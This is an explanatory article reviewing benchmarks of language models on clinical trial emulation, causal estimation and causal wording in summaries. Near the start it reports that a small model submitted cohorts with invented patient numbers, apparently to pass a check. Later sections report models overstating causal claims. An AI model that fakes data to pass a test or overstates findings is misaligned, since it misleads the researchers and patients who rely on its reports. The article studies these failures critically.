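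Some failures came from ambiguity in the protocols. One study excluded patients with "malignant cancer", and the models disagreed about whether to exclude people whose records had a code for past breast cancer. A human analyst would ask the doctor who wrote the protocol. An examiner could accept either reading if the agent states which one it used. A less excusable failure came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model that submitted 27 cohorts containing invented patient numbers, apparently to pass the check that came before the questions.

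Li, He and colleagues also had GPT-5 inspect up to 100 patients from each cohort. They rejected a cohort only if GPT-5 found more than 80% of these patients ineligible, so a cohort with 79 ineligible patients out of 100 would have passed. The inspection also couldn't find eligible people whom the agent had left out. Most agents' success rates fell by only two or three percentage points after this screening, but the rule was so lenient that the small drop is little evidence that the remaining cohorts were sound.

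A bigger limitation is that answers are graded against whatever the paper reported. If the paper credited treated patients with immortal time, an agent that copied the mistake would get full marks and one that corrected it would probably fail. Some of the studies couldn't be emulated trials. One sorts patients with an irregular heartbeat by an index of blood sugar, blood fats and body weight, which no trial could assign. The papers are also public, so recall may have inflated the scores.

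### Filling in a form instead of writing code

One way to prevent coding mistakes is to stop the model from writing code. In THESEUS, a system that Kim, Kim and colleagues describe in *From study design to executable code* (*JAMIA Open*, July 2026), the model reads a description of a study and fills in a structured form. A person can check the form before a conventional program turns it into code by fixed rules. This is possible because the system works only with databases converted to a common format, which hospitals in many countries now use.

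The researchers tested eight models on 30 published emulations, 15 of which had used the common format and its software. They scored the models on four settings: the study period, the follow-up window, the adjustment for confounding and the statistical model for the outcome. Average accuracy was 93% to 97% on the 15 that had used the format and 82% to 95% on the others.

An average score doesn't show how many studies had a mistake. GPT-5.5 scored 95% on the second group, but it got the study period wrong in one of the 15 studies and the follow-up window wrong in two. Two or three studies would therefore have run with at least one wrong setting.

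Of the four settings, the models did worst on the follow-up window. On the second group of studies, two of the smaller models got it right eight times out of 15, while the best two got it right 14 times. Kim and colleagues suspect that published papers describe the window less clearly and in more varied ways than the other settings.

Memory of the original studies probably doesn't explain the high scores. When the researchers rewrote the first 15 studies with different combinations of settings, GPT-5.5 got all four settings right in all 30 new descriptions.

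But the test left out most of the work in the steps listed earlier. The researchers picked out the relevant passages by hand and excluded studies whose methods the software didn't support. They also didn't ask the models to define the cohort, which they describe as one of the most complex and labor-intensive parts of an observational study. The results are good evidence that a model can copy a clear design into a form. A hospital could combine this approach with a separate check of the cohort.

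### EmulatRx and other systems that reproduce trials

EmulatRx, which researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York published in July 2026, attempts every step of building an emulated trial. It divides the work among five agents. One reviews past trials and outlines a design, another writes the database queries, a third checks that the design makes medical sense, a fourth estimates the effect, and a supervisor coordinates them. A human expert can stop the process and correct a decision.

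The researchers tried the system on records of patients with conditions including heart failure, septic shock and Alzheimer's disease. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's announcement, *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*, it reproduced "many previously reported treatment effects". The announcement doesn't give the figures needed to judge that claim, including how many trials the system attempted, how close the estimates had to be and how often an expert stepped in.

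Li, Feng and colleagues ran an adapted version of EmulatRx on their 1,024-table database. Its programs ran in 23 of 48 attempts, but 20 of those 23 returned an empty list of patients, and none of the 48 produced a fully correct cohort. Whether the code runs can therefore be a nearly useless measure of success. VirtualTrialHarness produced 44 fully correct cohorts, but the comparison wasn't neutral because VirtualTrialHarness's own team had adapted EmulatRx to their test and output format.

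Other groups have compared such systems with trials. *TRIALSCOPE* (Schneider, 2025) describes a framework that uses language models to extract patient data from medical records and has reproduced the results of lung and pancreatic cancer trials. In Phylo's *Scaling Agentic Clinical Trial Emulation Using Real-World EHR Data at Mount Sinai* (2026), an agent called Biomni emulated five trials of blood thinners three times each, using a New York hospital system's records. The newer drugs looked less beneficial in the emulations than in the trials. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for this, and its 95% ranges contained all four trial results that they checked this way.

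The corrected results are weak evidence that Biomni can find a drug's effect from records. The correction for each trial used the published results of the others, and Biomni had also searched the literature for how much results from records and trials usually differ for each drug. There were only four trials, and Phylo, which makes Biomni, doesn't report how wide the ranges were.

### Causal diagrams for steroids in COVID-19

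In *Leveraging Generative AI for Interpretable Clinical Decision Making Through Causal Graphs*, Ahsen, Kittani and colleagues asked both models and people to draw a causal diagram for the effect of steroids on deaths from COVID-19 within 28 days. The researchers used each diagram to decide which variables to adjust for in the records of 2,074 patients at the same New York hospital system, then compared the estimates with the results of the RECOVERY trial.

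At a healthcare conference, three human teams drew diagrams in a contest for people without formal training in causal inference. A year later, the researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini Pro 2.5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus for diagrams. The researchers also drew a minimal diagram that adjusted only for age.

The researchers had already prepared the cohort, sorted patients by severity and chosen a method that avoided immortal time bias, so neither the models nor the people built the emulated trial. Both received descriptions of the variables but no patient records.

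For each diagram, the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 random resamples of the patients in each of three severity groups. They defined coverage as the share of the 1,500 estimates that fell inside RECOVERY's 95% confidence interval for the same group.

| Diagram | Variables adjusted for | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 | 62.4% |
| Human team 1 | 5 | 61.6% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 4 | 61.3% |
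| Age alone | 1 | 59.7% |
| Human team 2 | 5 | 59.3% |
| Human team 3 | 4 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus | 9 | 57.3% |

The scores span only five percentage points, and age alone came fourth of eight. One reason is that every diagram scored 0% for the most severely ill patients, so none could have scored above 67%. Ahsen and colleagues suggest that this group was too small or that the records lacked important confounders. If so, no choice of the available variables would have been enough for these patients.

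The measure is also too easy to satisfy. RECOVERY's intervals ran from 0.92 to 1.55 for the mildest cases and from 0.72 to 0.94 for the middle group. Because 0.93 lies inside both, a program that ignored the patient records and always output 0.93 would have scored 67%, higher than every model and every team.

Ahsen and colleagues report that o3 did better than age alone, with a p-value of 0.032. Their test treats the 1,500 estimates as independent, although they all come from the same 2,074 patients. Running 15,000 resamples would have made the p-value far smaller without adding any patients. The researchers also did not correct the p-value for comparing seven diagrams with age alone. A simple correction would raise it to about 0.22.

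Three of the four models' diagrams needed human edits before the analysis would work properly. The researchers removed adjustments for heart disease and sex from o3's diagram, and for four variables from Claude Opus's. They also removed an adjustment for a marker of inflammation from DeepSeek R1's diagram, because steroids may save lives partly by reducing inflammation, and adjusting for it could hide that benefit. A design test should catch fatal errors like this one, but the researchers corrected it before the scoring. The human teams had also revised their diagrams during the contest, so neither set of scores is for a first attempt.

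RECOVERY's results were already public, and the instructions described the trial being emulated. Recall is still less of a threat here than in a test that asks for a number, because a model can't write a remembered result into a diagram. A model could remember which variables other researchers had adjusted for, but so could people, and the best human team worked from the literature.

Clinicians who didn't know who had drawn each diagram rated the plausibility of its arrows from 0 to 3. The models averaged 2.37 and the people 2.38. This score doesn't account for arrows a diagram leaves out, so the age-only diagram has the maximum of 3.

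Three of the six researchers work for cStructure, the company whose software the contestants used to draw their diagrams, so they had a stake in showing that diagrams help. One of their main arguments is that models did far worse when asked to write a conventional analysis without a diagram. Coverage in the three severity groups then ranged from 0.6% to 37%, and DeepSeek's model produced no estimate. But the models with diagrams were given a finished analysis, while the others had to write their own. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of drawing a diagram from the benefit of using someone else's working code.

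The failed analyses may be the most useful part of the study for an examiner. Ahsen and colleagues found that all of these analyses mishandled the daily records, the rules for who could start treatment, and immortal time. Building the emulated trial was the hard part, and in the main contest everyone started with it already built.

### A correct cohort and a wrong conclusion

A model could select every patient correctly, and so deserve full marks for its database work, but still get the effect badly wrong, as the researchers who studied digoxin did. In KEYNOTE-189, a trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, the drug cut the death rate by about half (hazard ratio 0.49). In *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial*, an emulation of that trial in health records gave a hazard ratio of 0.95, which suggests almost no benefit. Possible reasons for the difference include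 confounding by indication, patients who switched treatments and inaccurate diagnoses.

A small error in the cohort can also have a large effect on the result. In the kidney example, the agent with the wrong date kept 1,700 of the 2,000 correct patients, an overlap of 85%, but its estimate showed none of the drug's harm. Another agent might lose 300 patients at random because of a fault in linking their records. Its overlap would also be 85%, but its risk ratio would stay close to 1.41. Both agents would fail a test that requires an exact match and pass one that accepts 80% overlap.

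The examiner can distinguish harmless mistakes from serious ones by having experts write the analysis code in advance and running it on both the model's cohort and the experts' own. If the two estimates are close, the model's mistakes were mostly harmless. If they differ as much as 1.41 and 1.00, the model has made a serious mistake, and the examiner can look through the excluded patients to find it. This works even when no trial exists, although it can't reveal a bias that the experts' cohort shares.

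## Testing whether an executed analysis recovers the right effect

After an agent finds the right patients, it still has to estimate the effect, and its code can run without errors but estimate the wrong thing. For example, one line of code can divide the raw death rate among users of the useless drug by the rate among non-users, but the result is 0.47 when the true ratio is 1.0.

*ReplicatorBench* (2026) scores agents against replications by human experts in the social sciences. It found that agents could often carry out complicated computations and fix their own crashes, but they didn't consistently reach the right verdict on whether a finding had replicated.

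### Four layers of one analysis

*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) splits a causal analysis into four layers and scores each one separately. (Yonghong Zhang, of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, is not the Zhang who compared models with 46 protocols.) Suppose students get a scholarship if they score at least 60 on an exam, and the question is whether the scholarship raises earnings.

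1. Method. The model should recognize a regression discontinuity, a design that compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it.
2. Design. It has to specify the estimand, the cutoff, the outcome, which students to include and what to assume about them.
3. Execution. The code has to run.
4. Recovery. The estimate has to match a reference estimate from the same data.

An early version of the benchmark had a regression discontinuity task like this. All nine models that tried it wrote programs that ran, but only six gave an acceptable answer. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both reported an effect of 5.075, when the reference estimate was 1.428. Both had run a standard statistical package on a truncated part of the data, which left only about 21 effective observations, yet the result looked as certain as any other regression discontinuity estimate.

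Agreement between models is weak evidence that their estimates are correct when the models may have learned the same flawed method. Without a reference estimate, an examiner might have been reassured because two companies' models agreed to three decimal places.

### The 426 programs that ran

For the third and fourth layers, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 datasets. These cover regression discontinuity, difference-in-differences, instrumental variables and event studies, which measure how an outcome such as a share price moves around the date of an event. Seven models each had one attempt per dataset to write the analysis in R, a statistical programming language.

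Of the 700 attempts, 426 ran. Sixty-six of those (15.5%) failed the check, 40 because the estimate differed from the reference by more than 50% and 26 because the output contained no usable estimate of the effect. The 50% limit is generous, since any estimate from 5 to 15 passes when the reference is 10. The table also shows the results with a 10% limit.

| | Ran, out of 100 | Wrong, 50% limit | Wrong, 10% limit |
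|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 6 (6%) | 22 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 16 (21%) | 25 (32%) |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 4 (5%) | 12 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 1 (2%) | 9 (18%) |
| o3 | 50 | 4 (8%) | 12 (24%) |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1) | 45 | 35 (78%) | 36 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 426 | 66 (15.5%) | 116 (27.2%) |

The 15.5% failure rate combines models with very different rates. Kimi and GPT-4o, both old, account for 51 of the 66 failures, while the other five models failed on 5% of the programs that ran. But the stricter error limit hardly changes Kimi's rate and nearly quadruples Opus's. Depending on how large an error the user can accept, the best model in the table is either almost always right or wrong about a quarter of the time. Gemini's perfect record is based on few programs because over half of its responses hit a length limit.

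Checking the estimated effect against the true one is more reliable than reading the write-up. A simple keyword score of the effect's stated direction matched the true direction for 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones. Asking the models how confident they were didn't help much either, because average confidence was almost the same on right and wrong answers for every model except Gemini.

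### Swapping in a better design

We can't tell from these results whether a wrong estimate came from a bad plan or bad code. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues built a "twin" for each of 23 published papers. Each twin is an invented dataset with the same structure as the paper's study but a different, secret effect.

A model reads the research question and a description of the data and setting, then commits to a design. The examiners store a digital fingerprint of the design so they can detect any later change. In a new session, the model receives its design with the names and descriptions of the twin's columns, and writes a Python program without seeing the values. The examiners run the program on 20 versions of the twin. An answer counts as recovered if the estimate is within half a standard error of the reference and the reported standard error is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the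 reference standard error.

They then repeat the second stage using a reference design instead of the model's own. Nine models took part, and the comparison excludes one defective pair. The first row below is calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Share of all runs | Model's own design | Reference design |
|---|---|---|
| Program ran | about 42% | about 55% |
| Estimate recovered | 21.1% | 53.6% |
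| Estimate and standard error recovered | 15.0% | 51.5% |

When the models used their own designs, only about half of the programs that ran produced the right estimate. This is stronger evidence than the 15.5% figure that successful execution does little to show an estimate is right. Even when the design passed the design check and the program ran, the model recovered both numbers only 38.7% of the time.

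Even with the reference design, 48.5% of the runs failed, so Zhang and colleagues are right to conclude that a good design isn't sufficient. But roughly 45 of those 48.5 percentage points are programs that never ran. Among the 66 cases in which the program ran under both designs, the recovery rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5% with the reference design. Those cases may have been easier, but it looks as if most models that can get the code to run can also carry out a correct design.

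The programs that didn't run were also written under unusually strict conditions. Each model had one attempt, a limited number of tokens and no statistics library. Every program GPT-4o wrote broke the rules in the same way, so none ran. An agent in ordinary use would see the error message and try again.

In a follow-up, the models got one chance to repair each failed attempt. They then got a correct answer for at least one dataset in 22.9% of the cases where nothing had run, but in only 7.1% of the cases where the program had run and every answer was wrong.

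In a pilot study, GPT-5.6 committed to estimating a firm's normal share returns from at least 120 trading days before an event, but the twin contained only 60 trading days per firm. Its program checked for this and stopped instead of quietly switching to another design. The benchmark recorded a failure to execute, but a test of trustworthiness should probably count stopping here as a form of abstention.

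### How much the reference design gave away

The reference design came with instructions about units, which rows to use and how to calculate the standard error, and the models couldn't have known some of these from the original description. Better causal reasoning therefore doesn't explain all of the jump from 15.0% to 51.5%.

The pass rate for the designs depended on how much models were expected to guess. At first, only 23 of 187 designs (12%) passed. After reviewers dropped mismatches on points that the description didn't settle, 140 (75%) passed. Zhang and colleagues decided which mismatches to drop without knowing which model had written each design, and they don't base any claim on the 75%.

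Another concern is that Claude agents built the reference designs, and the two Claude models did best with them. Without those two models, recovery still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. The researchers then built six new pairs to check the result, and recovery rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. On the last two pairs, for which the researchers had fixed every instruction in advance, the whole improvement came from the Claude models. Those models might be better at hard problems, or they might share habits with the agents that built the reference designs.

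CausalVerify doesn't cover matching, propensity scores (the estimated chance that each person gets the treatment) or similar methods, which is its largest gap for anyone interested in medical records. Researchers usually use these methods to address confounding when no cutoff or policy change is available. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model could have analyzed the digoxin records correctly.

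### The right method with the wrong details

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) includes ordinary adjustment for confounders. Its 174 questions cover 139 published datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks, including the one by Hernán and Robins.

The model gets a question, a data file and a description of the variables. It must return a structured design and an estimate with its standard error, which the grader marks separately. For the design to pass, the control variables must include everything in a minimal set needed to remove confounding and nothing from a list of harmful controls, such as variables that the treatment affects. A target trial protocol needs a similar check using experts' lists.

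Sawarni and colleagues tested one model, GPT-5.3, which could run code:

| | Questions | Right method | Whole design right | Median error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 63 (94%) | 40 (60%) | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 42 (95%) | 5 (11%) | 21.0% |
| Adjustment for confounders | 40 | 16 (40%) | 12 (30%) | 4.0% |
| Instrumental variables | 22 | 19 (86%) | 8 (36%) | 50.1% |
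| All, with one randomized trial | 174 | 141 (81%) | 66 (38%) | 13.5% |

Naming the method was much easier than getting every detail right. The most common mistake, in 42 of the 108 failed designs, was to leave out a necessary control variable. In questions about gender quotas in parliaments and spending on public health, for example, GPT-5.3 listed no controls, while the reference design adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, including its trade and the aid it received.

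GPT-5.3 failed more subtly on a study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's views on gender roles. Families with many daughters may differ from other families, so the researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is more or less random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 picked the right treatment and outcome but missed the instrument and proposed an ordinary adjusted comparison.

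Two of the worst figures in the table may overstate the model's errors. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model called the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key called it a "conditional" one. Economists often use the model's term for this effect. If the examiner accepted both terms, the share of fully correct designs could rise from 38% to as much as 54%.

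GPT-5.3 scored 40% on adjustment because it made the same mistake on 24 of the 40 questions. In those 24, it treated data on home visits to infants as a randomized trial. It chose the right method on the other 16. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. The model may instead have recalled the original program, which was a randomized trial. A statistician later removed some of the treated families from the data to make it observational.

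The model's estimates were right more often than its designs. They fell inside the reference study's 95% confidence interval 83.3% of the time, and only two questions produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some wrong designs therefore led to acceptable estimates, so scoring only the estimates would have missed the design errors. For example, GPT-5.3 wrongly described most of the home-visit studies as randomized, yet its median error was smallest on the adjustment questions.

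### Scoring the whole analysis

The third benchmark, *CauSciBench* (ICML 2026), has over 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and invented scenarios. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues ask a model to choose the method and variables, calculate the effect and interpret it. For the published studies, they rewrote the original analysis in Python where they could get the code. They also edited questions to remove hints about the method.

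The models did worse on published studies than on textbook examples or invented data. GPT-5-mini's score for choosing a method, averaged over four prompt styles, was 54 out of 100 on published studies and 82 on each of the other two. Recall of famous textbook datasets probably doesn't explain the difference, since the model scored just as well on invented data, which it couldn't have memorized. Acharya and colleagues point to the published studies' messier data, larger number of variables and more complicated designs.

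Of the four OpenAI models that *CauSciBench* compares on published studies, o3 had the best method score (65) and GPT-4o-mini had the worst (18). All four identified the outcome correctly more than 90% of the time, but chose the right control variables only 49% to 55% of the time. In unclear cases, the models tended to fall back on ordinary regression. The paper's summary for general readers describes this as defaulting to methods that capture correlation rather than causation.

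Software can help a model choose a method. *Causal AI Scientist* leads the model through a decision tree, then checks the chosen method's assumptions against the data before estimating the effect. It had the best average score on the benchmark across model families, though some individual models did better with other prompts.

One of the sample questions asks how education affects earnings. The data come from a 1993 study by the economist David Card, who used living near a college as an instrument. The reference answer is 0.132, meaning that an extra year of school raises wages by roughly 13%, with a standard error of 0.049. It's a convenient case for comparing how strict the three benchmarks are:

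| Rule for a correct estimate | Answers it would accept |
|---|---|
| CauSciBench: within 5% | 0.125 to 0.139 |
| CausalVerify's twins: within half a standard error | 0.108 to 0.156 |
| CausalVerify's 100 datasets: within 50% | 0.066 to 0.198 |
| CausalReasoningBenchmark: inside the 95% interval | 0.036 to 0.228 |

Ordinary regression, the mistake this question is designed to catch, gives about 0.075 in the usual textbook version of these data. The last two rules would accept that answer. The 5% rule would reject it, but would also reject a sound analysis that used slightly different control variables, because the study's own standard error is about seven times the permitted error. No single cutoff solves this problem, but an examiner can calculate in advance what the most tempting mistakes would give and leave out questions where the wrong answer falls too close to the right one.

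### Which number counts as the truth

All these scores depend on where the reference number came from. In an invented example, a published paper on the useless drug ignored illness and reported a risk ratio of 0.47, while a trial reported 1.05. One agent copies the paper's method. Another notices that the records show who was ill, adjusts for illness, and gets 0.90, which differs slightly from 1.0 because of chance variation in the sample.

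| Answer key | Value | Agent that copied the paper (0.47) | Agent that adjusted (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 0.47 | Pass | Fail |
| Canonical estimator, run on the same records | 0.90 | Fail | Pass |
| Simulated effect, if the patients are invented | 1.00 | Fail | Pass, if the rule allows for chance |
| Trial result | 1.05 | Fail | Pass, if the rule allows for chance |

Comparing an agent's result with a published estimate can show whether the agent can follow a description of somebody else's analysis. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tests this with 48 social science papers. The agents get the data and a description of the methods with the numbers hidden, and have to write the code. The best agents did quite well. People had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, but even a confounded analysis is reproducible if the same data and methods give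 the same results again.

This kind of test, like RWE-bench, penalizes an agent that corrects a paper's mistake, as the first row of the table shows. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing studies with a clear and defensible design from large reanalysis projects. They still accept only one design per question, though they acknowledge that others may be defensible.

It can even be hard to agree on what a paper found. For CausalVerify, a person read 30 papers without seeing the labels a group of language models had given them. The models had settled on a direction for the effect (or on "unclear") for 21 of the papers, and the person agreed with only 10 of those labels.

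A canonical estimator is an analysis that the examiner fixes in advance and runs on the same data the model is given. Grading against its estimate avoids penalizing the model for an unlucky sample. In 58 of CausalVerify's 100 datasets, the canonical estimate differed by at least 10% from the effect the researchers had built into the data. They first graded against the built-in effect and counted 56.1% of the programs that ran as wrong. That share fell to 33.1% and then 15.5% as they switched to the canonical estimate, improved how they extracted answers from the output, and accepted more ways of reporting event studies. The final share was 14.9% in the 42 datasets where the canonical estimate and the built-in effect differed by less than 10%, so it doesn't seem to depend on which of them is used for grading.

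Matching the canonical estimate shows that a model did the expected calculation correctly, but the estimate and the model's answer can both be wrong about the effect in the same way. If the hospital never recorded illness, the canonical analysis also gives 0.47, and a model that reports 0.47 gets full marks for a false conclusion.

Simulations avoid this problem because the examiner knows the true effect even when it can't be recovered from the data. This is how CausalDS can grade abstentions. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run experiments in a simulated system, then simulates the repair each agent recommends. But simulations test a model only on the problems their designers built in.

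Of the four, only a trial result can reveal unknown confounding in real records, although the analysis and the trial can also disagree because of chance or differences between their patients.

When a trial exists, an examiner can use it with a canonical analysis to work out where an error came from:

model's estimate ÷ trial result = (model's estimate ÷ canonical estimate) × (canonical estimate ÷ trial result)

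For digoxin, the trial's ratio for deaths was 0.99, and the experts' matched analysis of the British records gave 1.29. If a model reported 1.35 from the same records, its estimate would be 1.36 times the trial's, or 1.05 × 1.30. The factor of 1.05 is a small error from the model's own calculation. The factor of 1.30 was already in the experts' analysis because of the records, the method or differences between the patients, so better code wouldn't have removed it.

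## Testing whether a model overstates causal claims when it reports research

A model overclaims when it states a causal conclusion more strongly, more broadly or more precisely than the evidence allows. For example, a model can match the experts' analysis of the digoxin records and still mislead its readers by writing that the drug raises the risk of death by 29%.

A model can overclaim by reporting an interval that is too narrow or by answering when the data don't justify an answer. It can also overclaim about someone else's study by describing it in stronger words than the study supports. Testing for this requires little more than published abstracts and a consistent way to grade the wording.

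### A ladder for causal wording

| Rung | Typical wording | What the writer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | "is associated with", "is linked to" | Two things tend to occur together |
| 2. Hedged cause | "may reduce", "appears to protect" | One might affect the other |
| 3. Cause | "reduces", "leads to", "prevents" | One does affect the other |
| 4. Advice | "patients should" | People should act on the effect |

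The first three rungs match the classes that *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) took from an earlier study of press releases and used to sort headlines. The fourth is included because readers act on advice. Advice is more than a stronger causal claim. A trial can prove that a drug prevents heart attacks, but whether patients should take it also depends on side effects, cost and the alternatives.

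A grader has to read whole sentences, because the same words can make a stronger or weaker causal claim depending on context. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 articles, found the term "risk factor" in 59 of them. Some researchers used it for a known cause, and others for something that doctors could target. A reasonable rule is to treat "risk factor" as an association unless the surrounding text implies that changing the factor would help.

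Another language model can do much of the grading, but people need to check a sample of its grades. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tested software that detects when a press release exaggerates a paper's conclusion. The software had the most trouble when one document contained a direct causal claim and the other an indirect one, a distinction that roughly matches the boundary between rungs 2 and 3.

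The ladder ranks phrases by how strong a causal claim they make, but readers may not notice the difference. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University on the claim that the painkiller Tylenol is connected with autism. The researchers expected people to agree most with "a mere link", less with "increases risk" and least with "causes". People agreed with all three at similar rates, except that those with a college degree were less likely to accept "causes". This is a reason to doubt that a softer verb is enough to keep readers from inferring causation, though it doesn't prove that people treat the phrases as synonyms, since anyone who believes that Tylenol causes autism should also agree that there is a link.

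### What a study licenses

The grader also needs to know the highest rung that the evidence supports, or the licensed rung. An examiner could start from these defaults:

| Evidence | Licensed rung |
|---|---|
| A survey that questions each person once | 1 |
| An observational study with a sound target trial design | 2, naming the main assumption |
| A large, well-run randomized trial | 3, for the people, treatment and outcome it tested |
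| Good evidence on benefits, harms and alternatives | 4 |

These defaults apply when a model reports a single study. The evidence as a whole easily justifies the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, even though nobody has run a trial that assigned people to smoke for decades.

The second row is the most disputed. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the medical journal *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomized trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it in observational studies. In *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, a 2026 editorial in the *BMJ*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth instead support a proposal that researchers with a causal question should report a causal answer and state the assumptions behind it, because reporting only an "association" hides what the researchers wanted to know. An examiner who agrees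 should accept "if the records captured every important difference between the patients, the drug reduced deaths", because the condition qualifies the claim as "may" would and is more informative.

The score is the model's rung minus the licensed rung. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used a similar score on papers about the inner workings of AI models, comparing each claim with the method behind it on a ladder of three rungs. Of 185 claims, 53.5% had wording that could imply more than the method supported, and 12.4% were two rungs too high. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the wording.

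A negative score also indicates a mistake. If a large trial shows that a drug prevents strokes, a summary that mentions only "an association" leaves out something patients need to know. A model that always wrote "is associated with" would never overclaim, so the test has to include trials whose results justify causal wording.

### One abstract and two summaries

Here is an invented abstract:

> We surveyed 4,000 office workers at one company. Poor sleep was less common among the 2,000 who usually walked after dinner (32%) than among the 2,000 who didn't (40%), an odds ratio of 0.71 (0.62 to 0.80). An evening walk may improve sleep.

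The licensed rung is 1, because people who sleep well may have more energy for a walk, and long working hours could prevent both walking and sleep. The abstract's last sentence is on rung 2, so the researchers have already overclaimed slightly. Two models then summarize the abstract.

> Summary A: Office workers at one company who walked after dinner were less likely to report poor sleep (32% against 40%). The survey can't show whether walking was the reason, because good sleepers may have more energy to walk.

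> Summary B: An evening walk cuts the risk of poor sleep by 29%. Anyone who sleeps badly should try one, although more research is needed.

| | Abstract | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rung | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Distance above the licensed rung | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Change from the abstract | – | Down 1 | Up 2 |
| People it covers | One company's office workers | The same | Anyone who sleeps badly |
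| Size of the difference | 8 percentage points | 8 percentage points | "29%", which is wrong |

Summary B overclaims in all three ways. Its advice is too strong, "anyone" is too broad, and its number is wrong because the model treated an odds ratio as a ratio of risks. A fall from 40% to 32% is a relative reduction of 20%. The remark about more research gets no credit because readers can't learn from it what might be wrong with the finding.

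The grader should score each summary by its highest rung, since a reader can easily remember the advice and forget the caveat. The rungs are in order but not evenly spaced, so an average gap of 1.5 wouldn't mean much. It is better to report how many summaries were at the licensed rung, one above it, and so on.

### When the source has already overclaimed

Overstated causal claims like those in the invented abstract are common in published social science. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Isch, Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published an analysis of 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which capture people at a single point in time. According to the paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, an average of 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the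 annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that the rate in 2024 was 84% in business research and 46% in sociology. It also reports that causal language was more common in more prestigious journals, appearing in 54.4% of abstracts from journals above the median rank and 43.3% of abstracts from those below it.

A language model classified the articles, and comparison with human coders suggested that it slightly undercounted causal language. But two of the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals and found that only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had designs that supported stronger wording.

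The team also tested how the wording affects readers. They recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and most of them read one of 28 real abstracts in one of four versions before summarizing it in their own words. The team gave the same versions to GPT-4.1. The table shows how many of the summaries made a causal claim, based on figures that Silicon Canals reports:

| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
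|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, plus a note that the design can't establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, plus the note and "AI" feedback on the problems | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The warning note didn't significantly change how people wrote their summaries, but it more than halved GPT-4.1's rate of causal claims. Rewriting the abstract to remove its causal claims worked best on people and barely affected GPT-4.1, which still made a causal claim in nine out of ten summaries. An examiner who tried only one of these changes could reach the wrong conclusion about the model. Trying only the note, for example, would show that GPT-4.1 can use a warning but not that it adds causal claims of its own, which matters because real abstracts seldom come with a warning.

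Wording may affect what people repeat more than what they believe. Readers were less likely to agree that a study provided causal evidence after any of the three changes, though on average they still leaned towards agreeing. None of the versions made a significant difference to whether readers thought changing one thing would change the other. Readers may have relied on what they already thought about the topic.

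### Inheriting, amplifying and correcting

A model can repeat an overclaim from its source, amplify it or correct it. The total number of overclaims doesn't show which it did. Suppose 46 of 100 cross-sectional abstracts use causal language. A model that copies the wording of every abstract will produce 46 causal summaries, but it adds no overclaims of its own. An erratic model that corrects 23 of the 46 and adds a causal claim to 23 of the other 54 will also produce 46.

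Comparing each summary only with its abstract is no better, because it counts a copied overclaim as a faithful summary. Comparing it only with the licensed rung reveals the overclaim but not where it came from. An examiner needs both comparisons, ideally on two versions of every abstract that differ only in their wording:

| Abstract's wording | Summary's wording | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
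| Too strong | Equally strong | Inherited the overclaim |
| Too strong | Stronger still | Amplified it |
| Too strong | At the licensed rung | Corrected it |
| At the licensed rung | Too strong | Added an overclaim |
| At the licensed rung | The same | Reported the study faithfully |

For many purposes the examiner can count an added overclaim as amplification, since either way the model's claim is stronger than its source's. If the model reads the whole paper, the examiner has to read it too. In a sample that Isch and colleagues checked by matching individual claims, 11 of 25 articles with purely descriptive abstracts made a matching causal claim somewhere in the full text. A model that repeated such a claim would have inherited the overclaim, but an examiner who checked only the abstract would think the model had added it.

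Isch and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 articles each, with four prompts. When the prompt asked for plain language or for the study's real-world significance, both ordinary requests, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the articles' abstracts did. According to the paper's abstract, some summaries removed hedges and some introduced causal claims where the article had described only associations. The university's own account, Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, also warns about asking models to simplify research.

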